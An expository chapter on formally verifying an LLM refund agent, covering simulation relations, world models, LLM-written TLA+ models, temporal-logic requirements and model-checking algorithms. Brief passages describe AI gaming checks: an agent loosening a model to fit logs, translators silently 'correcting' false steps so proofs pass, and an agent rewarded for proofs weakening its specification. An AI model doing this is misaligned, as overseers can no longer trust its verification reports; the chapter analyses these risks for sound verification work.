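Nobody can compare infinitely many traces one by one, but it is enough to compare single steps. A simulation is a relation R between the states of C and the states of M with three properties:

1. R relates every initial state of C to an initial state of M.
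2. Related states have the same label.
3. If R relates c to m, and C has a step from c to c′, then M has a step from m to some m′ such that R relates c′ to m′.

By induction, M can match any run of C step by step. Suppose that the shop's code rejects any refund before verification, so the modeller has deleted the step to s3. The code also counts failed identity checks and, after the third, allows only "close". The code's states include s0 paired with a count of 0, 1, 2 or 3, and R relates all four to the model's state s0. A failed check raises the count, and the model matches this with the loop at s0. The model therefore simulates the code, so the proof that no refund precedes verification also applies to the code.

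The model has no counter, so in one of its runs the agent keeps asking forever. The liveness requirement "every request eventually ends in a refund or a closure" is therefore false in the model, although it is true of the code as long as the agent keeps acting. A failed proof may thus be a false alarm when the model allows runs that the code does not. Conversely, a liveness property proved of the model may still fail in the real program, because the program can crash. The simulation guarantees only that the model can match the steps the program takes, not that the program keeps taking them. This does not matter for safety, because a violation of a safety property always shows in a finite part of a run.

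Now suppose that the code does not reject unverified refunds, but the modeller believes that it does and deletes the step to s3. The proof that the model satisfies the rule is correct, but the real agent breaks the rule by taking the step that the model omits.

Models that leave out some of a system's possible behaviours are still useful for finding bugs, since any violation in such a model is also a violation in the full one. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way. It is a system of AI coding agents that writes models of existing software and searches them for errors. It builds a reference model of a program, then restricts it to particular scenarios, for example by forbidding server crashes, so that the search reaches deeper. Specula keeps the details that the requirements depend on. For a program that stores entries in a hash table, the model includes the markers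 on each slot, because losing a marker could lose an entry, but omits the hash function, because no requirement depends on it.

### Learned world models

A modeller can write down the refund agent's five states by hand, but not how every street looks to a camera. Researchers therefore train networks, called world models, to predict what an agent will observe or what will happen after each action. Such a model may allow some behaviour that cannot occur and rule out other behaviour that can, and then neither direction of the argument above applies.

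Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, studied a car that must brake before hitting an obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a camera image and another decides how hard to brake. For verification, they replaced the camera with a small network g(s, z), which generates the image for a state s (distance and speed) under conditions z, such as the lighting. Each component of z is a physical quantity with a stated range, so it is clear which conditions a proof covers. They divided the possible starting states into 10,000 cells and tried to prove, for each cell, that the car always stops in time.

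With colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found a failing run in another 3,498. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. In an easier version with grey images and an image generator from earlier work, they resolved every cell, whereas the best previous method had left 38% unresolved.

The model is permissive about the conditions z, which can change at every step, twenty times a second. But the images that the network g generates may be wrong. Its colour images scored 0.823 for similarity to driving-simulator images that it had not seen in training, on a scale where identical images score 1. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the network to the camera it replaces. The 4,677 proofs therefore apply to a car that gets its images from g, not from a camera.

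Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that a learned model should carry an estimate of its own error and update it as the agent collects data. In one example, a delivery robot has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. Its world model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. A verifier that relied only on the prediction would approve the route, whereas one that tracked the error would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had more data. The proposal is a research agenda, and Delgrange notes that current error estimates are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment, which an agent that keeps learning does not have.

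Another option is to have a machine write the world model as a program instead of using an opaque model. Delgrange suggests that a language model could write it in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models, and revise it when a model checker finds a fault. The framework in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) also uses readable transition programs. People can check directly whether such a program is coherent, but they can only guess whether a network is. However, this approach covers fewer environments, because somebody has to know the law that governs an environment before a program can state it.

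### Models written by language models

A readable program may still describe the wrong system. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models describe real software. It uses eleven systems of 175 to 5,360 lines of code, including locks from an operating system and programs that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The language model receives the source code and has to write a model of the system in TLA+, a widely used language for describing transition systems by their variables, initial conditions and actions.

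The benchmark has four phases. First, a parser checks the syntax. A model checker then runs the model and records which actions work without errors. For conformance, engineers add logging to the real system, run it, and check whether the TLA+ model can reproduce the logged behaviour. Finally, the model checker tests whether the model satisfies properties that the system should have, such as "at most one thread holds the lock". A newer version of the conformance phase splits each log into windows, each containing an action and the states before and after it, and checks every window separately to identify which action is wrong.

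In the 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4 got full marks on the simplest lock. The models were also tested on Etcd, a data store whose servers use the Raft method to agree on a shared log. Working directly from the code, Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 7.69% of Etcd's logged actions, while three other language models failed the syntax check. By May 2026, most of the language models tested had syntax scores near 100%, but scores averaged about 46% for conformance and 41% for the required properties, according to SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?*, an article by the team behind the benchmark.

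The article opens with a model of Etcd that Claude wrote. The model passed the syntax check, ran without trouble and looked polished, but it was essentially the one from the appendix of the Raft paper and had very little to do with how Etcd works. A reader who knew Raft but not Etcd's code could easily have approved it.

Claude Sonnet made two more errors with ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers and has them elect a leader. In the real code, a server's new vote overwrites its old one. Sonnet's model kept both votes in a set, so it could enter states with surplus votes that never occur in ZooKeeper. The second error involved election rounds. When a real server receives a message from a later round than its own, it advances its round number and then processes the message. Sonnet's model could only process messages from the server's current round or earlier, so it missed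 states that the real system enters in every election.

SIGOPS presents these as opposite errors, one allowing impossible states and the other excluding real ones. But the vote error does both. When a server changes its vote, ZooKeeper keeps only the new vote, whereas the model keeps both and has no step to the state ZooKeeper reaches. A simulation permits the model to have extra behaviours, but this model also lacks a real one, so a safety proof on it would not carry over to ZooKeeper.

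Five of the benchmark's seven distributed systems are variations on consensus or leader election, a limitation criticised in a 2026 review also titled *SysMoBench*. The conformance score also depends on who or what matches the names in the model to the names in the log. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), an AI agent that was free to interpret the names gave one TLA+ model 19 out of 19. A checker with a fixed list of names scored a JavaScript model written by the same language model no higher than a model in which nothing ever changes.

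The 46% describes language models without specialised tools, and other methods have since done better. On five other systems, Cheng, Su and colleagues report that Specula with Claude Opus 4.8 reached 100% conformance, compared with 70% for a plain coding agent and 75% for one with standard TLA+ tools. Specula requires each model to reproduce the logs and to satisfy the known properties of the protocol. The second check is necessary because an agent can make any log fit by loosening the model, for instance by letting a server vote for anyone at any time. Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems. Even so, its developers say they cannot formally guarantee that its models are faithful, and a score of 100% covers only the behaviour that the logs recorded.

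For the refund agent, a tool like this could model the ordinary code that checks credentials and moves money. The language model has no source code that spells out its steps, so it is safest to model it as able to request any action at any time.

### Testing a model against the system

Engineers can compare a model with a running system in two ways, and *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) describes a database company's attempt at each. In trace-checking, they record what the system does and check that the model allows it. This can reveal behaviour that the model lacks, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety proof. In test-case generation, they take runs of the model and check that the system can follow them, which can reveal behaviour that only the model has.

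The trace-checking attempt failed after ten weeks. It took a month just to record a consistent snapshot of the multithreaded program. The model also deliberately simplified the transfer of leadership between servers, so that the old leader stepped down and the new one took over in a single step. In the real system these are two steps, so the recorded traces never matched the model. Davis concludes that the team should have made the model more realistic, and that visible events such as network messages are easier to record than a program's internal state.

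Test-case generation worked well on a smaller problem, the rules for merging several people's edits to the same list. An engineer translated the rules into TLA+ in two weeks. The model checker crashed on one combination of edits, which exposed an infinite recursion in the original code. After removing the operation that triggered it, the engineer generated 4,913 tests, one for each run of a small version of the model. These tests covered every branch of the code, compared with 21% for the existing handwritten tests and 92% for millions of random tests.

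Both methods are easier to apply to the refund agent. The shop already logs identity checks, refunds and closures, so a short script can translate each conversation into a sequence of labels and look for steps that the model lacks. Suppose the logs show that the agent closed a conversation, the customer reopened it the next day, and the agent then issued a refund. The model is wrong, because it has no step out of s4. Any proof based on it is in doubt until someone adds the missing step and repeats the proof. To find steps that exist only in the model, an engineer can replace the language model with a script that requests each action in each state. If the code rejects a refund in s0, the engineer can delete the step from s0 to s3.

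Logs cover only what has happened. In one SysMoBench run, an action of a lock received no score because the recorded run had never used that part of the code. Even if 3,000 independent conversations all fit the model, by the rule of three about one in 1,000 could still fail to fit. A modeller can reduce the risk of omitting behaviour by reading the code for steps missing from the logs, and by keeping any doubtful step in the model, where it can cause a false alarm but cannot hide a violation.

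## Writing requirements in logic

A model describes what the agent can do. Someone must still specify which of those behaviours are acceptable, in a formula that uses only the model's labels ("verified", "refunded" and "closed"). Most of the examples below use the guarded model, which is the refund agent's transition system without the unverified refund (the step from s0 to s3).

### Requirements on a single run

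Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli proposed for programs in 1977, describes one run at a time. Its formulas follow a short grammar, given here as in Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, but with letters for the operators:

φ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here ⊤ is always true, p is any label, X means "next" and U means "until". Let σₜ be the set of labels at moment t of a trace ω = σ₀σ₁σ₂… The symbols ¬ and ∧ keep their usual meaning, and the other rules are:

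ω, t ⊨ p if p is in σₜ

ω, t ⊨ X φ if ω, t+1 ⊨ φ

ω, t ⊨ φ U ψ if ω, k ⊨ ψ for some k ≥ t, and ω, j ⊨ φ for every j with t ≤ j < k

The two abbreviations used most in practice are F φ ("eventually φ"), which stands for ⊤ U φ, and G φ ("always φ"), which stands for ¬F¬φ. A trace satisfies φ if φ is true at moment 0.

In LTL, the shop's rule is

G(refunded → verified)

The trace ∅, {verified}, {verified, refunded}, … satisfies it. The trace ∅, {refunded}, …, which only the original model allows, violates it at moment 1.

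The formula contains nothing that means "before", so it captures the rule only because "verified" stays true in this model once it has become true. If verification could expire, the formula would be false whenever verification lapsed after a proper refund. The formula ¬refunded W verified avoids this. Here W ("weak until") means that there is no refund until the customer is verified, and it allows for the customer never being verified. Using U instead would be a mistake, because φ U ψ requires ψ to become true at some point, so ¬refunded U verified is false for a customer who leaves without being verified.

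The English word "until" can correspond to more than one LTL operator. Schön and colleagues give the example of a robot that, whenever it is at street 5, must stay out of parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. Their formula, G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)), also requires the robot to reach house 4, which the person giving the instruction may not have meant. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found, through three written surveys and a round of talk-aloud interviews, that researchers in formal methods and robotics misread LTL in much the same ways as learners.

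### Safety, liveness and conversations that end

The shop also wants every request to end in a refund or a closure:

F(refunded ∨ closed)

The guarded model violates this requirement, because it has no limit on failed checks and the agent can ask for ever.

G(refunded → verified) is a safety property because every trace that violates it has a finite beginning, in which the agent refunds an unverified customer, that no continuation can repair. F(refunded ∨ closed) is a liveness property because any finite beginning can still continue to a closure. Some requirements combine the two. For example, ¬refunded U verified is equivalent to (¬refunded W verified) ∧ F verified, where the first half is a safety property and the second a liveness property.

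A single entry in the shop's logs can show that the agent broke the safety rule, but no log of an open conversation can show a violation of the liveness rule, since the customer may reply tomorrow. Adding a deadline, such as "a refund or closure within 30 steps", turns the liveness rule into a safety property whose violation is visible at step 30.

Another solution is to use LTLf, which has the same operators as LTL but evaluates them on finite traces. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the plans of language-model agents because a plan is a finite sequence of actions. On a finished conversation, F(refunded ∨ closed) is false if neither event occurred.

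The last moment of a finite trace needs care. Suppose the agent must refund or close in the step after verification:

G(verified → X(refunded ∨ closed))

The guarded model satisfies this formula on infinite runs. The formula is false on the finite trace ∅, {verified}, {verified, refunded}, because "verified" is still true at the last moment and X requires a next moment. To make the formula true on this trace, the writer has to replace X with "weak next", which is true at the end of a trace by definition.

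### Possibility, power, knowledge and chance

A model satisfies an LTL formula only if all its runs do, so LTL cannot require that something be possible. Computation tree logic (CTL) can, because it puts a quantifier over paths in front of each temporal operator: A for "on every path from here" and E for "on some path from here". EF refunded requires that a refund be possible, which rules out an agent that refuses everybody. AG EF(refunded ∨ closed) requires that a conversation can still end, whatever has happened so far. The guarded model satisfies this formula but violates F(refunded ∨ closed), because its agent can keep asking for ever but can also close the request at any time.

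Formulas with E are riskier to transfer from a model to the real agent. If a model allows everything the agent can do plus some extra behaviours, any requirement that holds on all runs of the model also holds on all runs of the agent. But if the model allows a refund that the code never makes, EF refunded is true of the model and false of the agent.

CTL also does not distinguish the agent's choices from the customer's. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) does. Its models are the concurrent game structures of the previous section, and its operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means that the group A can ensure something whatever everyone else does. By the definitions in Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*,

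M, q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ if A has a strategy such that every path from q that follows it reaches a state where φ is true

The quantifiers have the same order as in realizability, "there is a strategy such that for all". In the guarded model, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F(refunded ∨ closed) is true because the agent can close the request. The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F verified is false because the customer may never show valid credentials, but ⟨⟨agent, customer⟩⟩F verified is true.

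A shop worried about fraud might require that no customer can force an unverified refund:

¬⟨⟨customer⟩⟩F(refunded ∧ ¬verified)

This is too weak. It holds even in the original model, where the agent can pay unverified customers, because the agent can always choose not to. A language model that a persuasive customer can talk into paying is more like the customer's ally than an opponent. The shop should therefore require ¬⟨⟨agent, customer⟩⟩F(refunded ∧ ¬verified), which is equivalent to G(refunded → verified) when there are only two players.

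In epistemic logic, Kₐ φ means "a knows φ", where Kₐ is the box of modal logic read as knowledge. The refund agent sees the result of the identity check, so K_agent verified is true whenever "verified" is. But if some impostors pass the check, the agent cannot tell from it whether a customer is genuine, so G(refunded → K_agent genuine) forbids every refund.

Knowledge operators are also the natural way to express confidentiality. Suppose that a stranger who types in email addresses must not find out which of them belong to customers:

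G(¬K_stranger account ∧ ¬K_stranger ¬account)

An agent that replies "no such account" for some addresses and asks for identification for others violates this formula, although no single reply looks wrong. A requirement that refused customers learn the reason would also use K.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces A and E with bounds on probability. The shop's third main requirement is that an impostor is refunded with probability at most 0.02:

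P≤0.02 [F refunded]

The shop evaluates the formula at a starting state where the customer is an impostor. In a Markov decision process, the bound must hold for every strategy the agent could follow. With the previous section's error rate of 0.01 per check, the formula is true when the agent allows two attempts (probability 0.0199) and false when it allows three (0.0297).

The starting state matters because the English sentence is easy to confuse with "at most 2% of conversations end with a refund to an impostor". If 1% of customers are impostors, this second requirement holds even when every impostor gets a refund.

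| Requirement | Formula | In the guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| No refund before verification | G(refunded → verified) | True |
| Every request ends in a refund or closure | F(refunded ∨ closed) | False without a limit on attempts |
| A refund is possible | EF refunded | True |
| The agent can always end a request | ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F(refunded ∨ closed) | True |
| The agent pays only people it knows to be genuine | G(refunded → K_agent genuine) | False if an impostor can pass the check |
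| An impostor is refunded with probability at most 0.02 | P≤0.02 [F refunded] | True with one or two attempts, false with more |

### True for the wrong reason

The formula G(refunded → verified) holds for an agent that never issues refunds. It also holds in a model where the label "refunded" is misspelt. In both cases the "if" part is never true, so the requirement would still hold if "verified" were replaced with any other formula, even a contradiction. This is called vacuous satisfaction, or vacuity. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant described the problem in 1994 under the name "antecedent failure". Vacuity usually depends on the model as well as the formula. The refund rule is a sensible requirement that is vacuous only in models where "refunded" is never true.

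A related fault is an assumption that no run satisfies. Suppose the shop's engineers believe that customers verify themselves at login, and they write the requirement (G verified) → F refunded. Every run of the guarded model starts in s0, where "verified" is false, so no run meets the assumption and the requirement is true. For the same reason, (G verified) → G ¬refunded is also true, although it says that under the same assumption a refund never happens.

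Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, caught a language model producing such an assumption. The model, Kimina, translates mathematics into the language of the proof assistant Lean. They gave it a step with a deliberate mistake: 3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right value is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² = 9 · 3ˣ = 9 · 5. Kimina's translation amounted to this:

For every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

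No natural number x satisfies the hypothesis 3^x = 5, because the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Anything follows from an impossible hypothesis, so Lean accepts a proof of the false claim. If x is a real number, x ≈ 1.46 satisfies the hypothesis and the conclusion is false, as it should be. Kimina did make x a real number when the step contained the correct value, 45.

Cornish and colleagues measured how common this is. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that people had checked, had a language model alter each step to make it wrong, and ran both versions through eight translation systems. An automatic prover then tried to prove or refute every translation. A provable translation of a wrong step is a "silent correction". All four systems trained specially for translation had high rates of silent correction, and Goedel, the best of them on correct steps, had the highest rate on the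 three harder sets of problems. Four general-purpose language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, had much lower rates. The method gives only a lower bound on unfaithful translation, because it misses any change of meaning that leaves a true step true or a false one false.

In *LeanSide* (2026), a tutoring system that translates students' proofs, experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). Systems trained to produce provable statements seem to repair mistakes as they translate, which is unhelpful when the purpose is to find mistakes in the original. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus of the company Runtime Verification see a similar risk when one AI agent writes both the specification and the proof, because an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it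 has to prove.

Requirements probably most often omit what everybody took for granted. For example, G(refunded → verified) allows the agent to pay a verified customer twice, or to pay into somebody else's account. *VERINA* (2025) describes a machine-written specification for a program that stores numbers as lists of digits. The specification accepted a list representing 012 because it did not rule out leading zeros.

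A specification can also be too weak and too strong at once. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. A specification written by a language model required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so a program that turned "b" into "Q" would pass. The specification also excluded valid inputs such as "+". The verifier reported no errors because the function met this specification.

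### How well language models translate requirements

Most people who know what a refund agent should do cannot write LTL, so researchers have tried using language models to translate for them. A frequently quoted result comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tests translation into PDDL, a language for planning problems. The language model reads a description of a starting situation and a goal, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, and writes the problem in PDDL. An algorithm then checks whether the result is equivalent to a reference version. GPT-4o wrote well-formed problems in 96.1% of cases and solvable ones in 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct. The best result, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B after extra training on the task. Many of the errors were formal rather than conceptual. The language models kept adding object types that these planning domains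 do not use.

Dantas and colleagues cite the range from 24.8% to 34.2% as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents. Newer language models score much higher. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave models up to three attempts at each of about 60 *Planetarium* problems. GPT-5.5 got 93.2% to 98.3% right, depending on the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right, while the small GPT-4.1-mini got 26.7% to 41.7%. The *Planetarium* descriptions closely follow the structure of the formal problem, which makes them easier to translate than ordinary speech. But when Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six language models on goals that video game testers had written in their own words, all six were more than 92% correct.

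How well language models translate requirements into temporal logic depends heavily on the requirement. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), six models translated 15 requirements into LTL. The average success rate on the first try was 100% for some requirements and 17% for the hardest. Allowing five tries raised that 17% only to 33%. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success falls as formulas get larger and their temporal operators more deeply nested, and that the length of the English sentence predicts success less consistently. Judged by formula size and nesting, the refund rule is easy to translate.

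For ATL, Aruta and colleagues wrote 1,100 examples by hand, deliberately including ambiguous sentences. For instance, "The agent and the supervisor can close any request" could mean that each can do it alone or that they can do it together, and the two readings have different formulas. The team's best specially trained small model reached an accuracy of 0.84, about the same as the 0.86 of the best commercial model.

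*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models formalise 227 university textbook theorems in Lean. A statement compiles if Lean finds it well-formed. To count as faithful, it also needed at least 9 points out of 10 from two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with search tools and error messages from Lean, got 87.2% of the statements to compile, but only 57.7% passed as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections among the statements that compiled. Adding Lean's error messages to plain GPT-5.2 raised the number of compiling statements from 54 to 203, but the number of faithful ones only from 45 to 127, so some of the repairs evidently made statements compile without preserving their meaning.

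One of the errors came from a convention in Lean's mathematical library, which defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The theorem was that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean statement left out the textbook's unstated assumption that the matrices have inverses. It is therefore false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but does not contain the identity.

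GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 do much better. Without tools, they produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, respectively, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each. A review by two language models found only 4 real translation errors among the 54 rejections, so most of the rejections were wrong. These results are tentative because Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, nobody audited the accepted statements, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

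Specifications of programs are closer to what an agent's guard code needs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) turns 581 programming-contest problems into specification tasks for Verus, a verifier for Rust. A language model must define which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. The benchmark grades each specification without a reference solution by converting it into a program and running it on cases with a known verdict, including inputs that contestants devised to break each other's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%, and three open-weight models on 21.5% to 25.5%. The faulty specifications omitted conditions on the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. Codex solved 153 of 187 problems in Python for which it had written a wrong specification, so being able to solve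 a problem does not guarantee being able to specify it. All six language models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, so these scores probably understate what is possible now.

### Checks before the proof

No tool can prove that a formula matches what a person meant, because the intention is not written in logic. But a writer can catch many mistakes with little effort before anyone attempts a proof.

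The quickest tests are for consistency. A solver can check that some trace satisfies all the requirements together, that some trace violates them, and that some run of the model meets the assumptions. The last test would have exposed the assumption `G verified`. Passing these tests is weak evidence that a formula has the intended meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator whose formulas were well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial in 86.2% of cases, but had the intended meaning in only 27.8%.

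To test for vacuity, the writer negates the "if" part of the rule and checks whether the negation always holds. For the refund rule, this formula is G ¬refunded. If the model satisfies it, the rule is true only because no refund ever happens. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes this test for requirements of the form "every request gets a response". Commercial model checkers now routinely test for vacuity, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), but the commands and test suites that decide whether an AI agent has finished its task have no equivalent check.

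Another method is to damage the model on purpose and see whether any requirement becomes false:

| Change to the guarded model | G(refunded → verified) | EF refunded | ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F(refunded ∨ closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | True | True |
| Let the agent refund in s0 | **False** | True | True |
| Remove the refund step from s1 | True | **False** | True |
| Remove the close step from s0 | True | True | **False** |
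| Let the agent refund again in s2 | True | True | True |

Each of the first three changes makes exactly one requirement false, so each requirement detects a change that the other two miss. None of them detects the second refund. To detect it, the shop needs another requirement, but it must first add a label because the model has no way to record that a refund happened twice.

To test a formula with example traces, the writer lists short runs that should pass and short runs that should fail, then evaluates the formula on each. The run ∅, {closed}, {closed}, … should pass, but ¬refunded U verified rejects it because verified never holds. Runs that should fail are just as important. If Agarwal and colleagues had tested only with valid inputs and correct outputs, Codex would have scored 77% instead of 58%. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026),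 106 of 110 machine-written specifications were equivalent to the manual ones, and adding tests that were expected to fail let Claude Opus 4.5 correct the other four.

Finally, somebody who has not seen the original requirement can translate the formula back into plain language, and the shop can compare the result with the original. A language model can do the translation, but it is less reliable at judging whether the two versions agree. When Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that had failed a test. A language-model critic in the study by Rosa and colleagues agreed with manual review in only 13 of 24 cases. Aruta and colleagues found that the strongest commercial models were the worst judges, because they rejected faithful translations worded differently from the reference. The comparison is therefore a job for someone who knows the shop's refund policy, preferably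 with the example traces at hand, since that person may well misread the formula.

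## Checking a model exhaustively

Even a model with five states can have infinitely many runs, so nobody can check a requirement by going through them one at a time. A model checker instead computes the set of states in which a formula is true and tests whether the initial state is in that set. Belardinelli's lecture course *Logics for Strategic Reasoning in AI* (Imperial College London, 2019) gives three possible outcomes: the formula is true, the formula is false and the tool returns a counterexample, or the tool runs out of time.

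### Labelling the states

The original refund agent can issue a refund at any moment. Its states are s0 (start), s1 (verified), s2 (refunded after verification), s3 (refunded without verification) and s4 (closed). In CTL the shop's rule is AG(refunded → verified), which is equivalent to

¬EF(refunded ∧ ¬verified)

or "no path leads to a refund without verification". The labelling algorithm works through the parts of this formula from the smallest to the largest and finds the states where each part is true:

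1. "Refunded" is true in {s2, s3}, and "verified" is true in {s1, s2}.
2. "Refunded ∧ ¬verified" is therefore true in {s3}. This is the set of bad states.
3. For EF, the algorithm starts with {s3} and adds every state that has a step into the set, until nothing changes. State s0 has a refund step into s3, so the set becomes {s0, s3}. No other state has a step into s0 or s3, so the set stops growing.
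4. The whole formula is true in the remaining states, {s1, s2, s4}.

The initial state s0 is not among them, so the model violates the rule.

The loop in step 3 depends on the equivalence EF φ ↔ φ ∨ EX EF φ, where EX means "in some next state". A bad state is reachable if the current state is bad or if a bad state is reachable from some next state. After k rounds, the set contains exactly the states that are at most k steps from a bad one. The set never shrinks and the model has only five states, so the loop must end.

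The algorithm can also record which step caused it to add each state. Following these records from s0 gives the counterexample s0, s3, in which the agent's first action is a refund. The algorithm adds each state to the set in the earliest possible round, so no shorter violation exists. The counterexample shows an engineer how the violation happens, but not which design decision caused it.

In the guarded model, code blocks the refund in s0. Only s3 itself now leads to s3, so the set of states that can reach a violation stays at {s3}. This set does not contain s0, so the rule holds on every run.

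The liveness requirement, AF(refunded ∨ closed), is false if some path avoids both outcomes forever. To find such paths, the algorithm starts with the set of states where the request is still open, {s0, s1}, and repeatedly deletes any state with no step to a state still in the set. It deletes s1, where the agent can only refund or close, but keeps s0, because a failed identity check leads back to s0. The counterexample is the infinite run s0, s0, s0, …, in which the customer's credentials always fail and the agent always asks again. A tool can print such a run as a finite path followed by a loop.

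This counterexample is a false alarm if the shop's code allows only "close" after three failed checks. The engineer can add the missing detail by splitting s0 into four states, one for each possible count of failures. In the first round, the algorithm deletes s1 and the state with three failures. It then deletes the states with two, one and no failures in turn. No states are left, so every request ends in the refined model. Tools can automate this procedure, which is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. They start with a coarse model, test whether the counterexample is real, and add detail only if it is not.

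### Searching for an accepted run

LTL formulas are true or false of whole runs, so a tool cannot simply label states with them. It looks for a run that violates the formula instead. Suppose the shop requires that every request ends once the customer is verified:

G(verified → F(refunded ∨ closed))

The negation is F(verified ∧ G¬(refunded ∨ closed)), which means that at some moment the customer is verified and from then on the request stays open. The tool translates this negation into a Büchi automaton, named after J. Richard Büchi. The automaton reads a trace one label at a time, and it accepts an infinite trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. For this formula two states are enough, an initial state a and an accepting state b:

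| From | Label | To |
|---|---|---|
| a | Any | a |
| a | Verified, but not refunded or closed | b |
| b | Not refunded or closed | b |

The automaton has a choice of moves at the moment of verification. It accepts a trace if at least one series of choices works.

Next, the tool runs the model and the automaton side by side, so each combined state is a pair such as (s1, b). In the guarded model, the automaton can move to b when it reads the label of s1. The next label comes from s2 or s4, and b has no move for "refunded" or "closed". No run can stay in b, so no run violates the requirement.

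Now suppose a programmer lets the agent wait in s1 while the payment service is down. With the new step from s1 to itself, the automaton can stay in b for ever, and the tool returns the counterexample s0, s1, s1, s1, …. There are finitely many pairs, so every accepted run repeats some pair that contains an accepting state, and the tool only has to find a reachable loop through such a pair.

Belardinelli points out that a model can satisfy neither an LTL requirement nor its negation. The original refund agent is an example, since some of its runs obey the refund rule and others break it.

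### What an agent can force

For ATL, the algorithm needs to know which outcomes a group of agents can bring about in one step. Belardinelli defines this set as

pre(A, Q) = the states where group A has a joint action that leads into Q, whatever the other agents do

We can model the original refund agent, without the guard, by treating the customer as a second player who decides which credentials to show. The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G(refunded → verified) means that the agent can keep to the rule for ever. The algorithm starts with the states that obey the rule, {s0, s1, s2, s4}, and deletes any state from which the agent cannot ensure that the next state is in the set. In s0 the agent can ask for identification, which leads to s0 or s1 depending on the customer. In s1 it can refund or close, and in s2 and s4 it waits. The algorithm deletes nothing, so the formula is true at s0.

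The same model therefore violates AG(refunded → verified) and satisfies ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G(refunded → verified). The agent has a safe strategy, which is never to refund in s0, but it also has unsafe runs because nothing makes it follow that strategy. If a language model chooses the shop's actions, the ATL result doesn't guarantee that they will be safe. It shows that a guard could enforce the rule without any change to the rest of the system, and the actions found during the check can be used to build a strategy.

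For goals that the agent has to reach, the set grows instead of shrinking. For ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F verified, the set starts as {s1, s2} and never gains s0, because the customer can keep showing invalid credentials. For ⟨⟨agent, customer⟩⟩F verified, it gains s0 in the first round.

### Checking probabilities

For a probabilistic requirement the algorithm computes a number for each state instead of a yes or no. The shop requires that an impostor gets a refund with probability at most 0.02, and the identity check wrongly passes an impostor with probability 0.01 per attempt. Let xₖ be the highest probability of a refund that any strategy of the agent can produce when k attempts remain. With no attempts left, x₀ = 0. Otherwise the worst strategy is to ask, and to pay if the check passes:

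xₖ = 0.01 + 0.99 · xₖ₋₁

| Attempts allowed | Highest probability of a refund | Within the bound of 0.02? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0199 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0297 | No |
| Unlimited | 1 | No |

The PRISM model checker computes such values from the query Pmax=? [F refunded]. With two attempts allowed, the model needs only six states: three for the number of attempts left, and one each for verified, refunded and closed.

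The two-attempt result has almost no margin. If the check wrongly passes 1.01% of impostors instead of 1%, the probability rises to 0.0201 and the requirement fails. A shop that estimates the error rate from a few thousand trials cannot tell these two rates apart, so it should verify the requirement over a range of rates or allow only one attempt.

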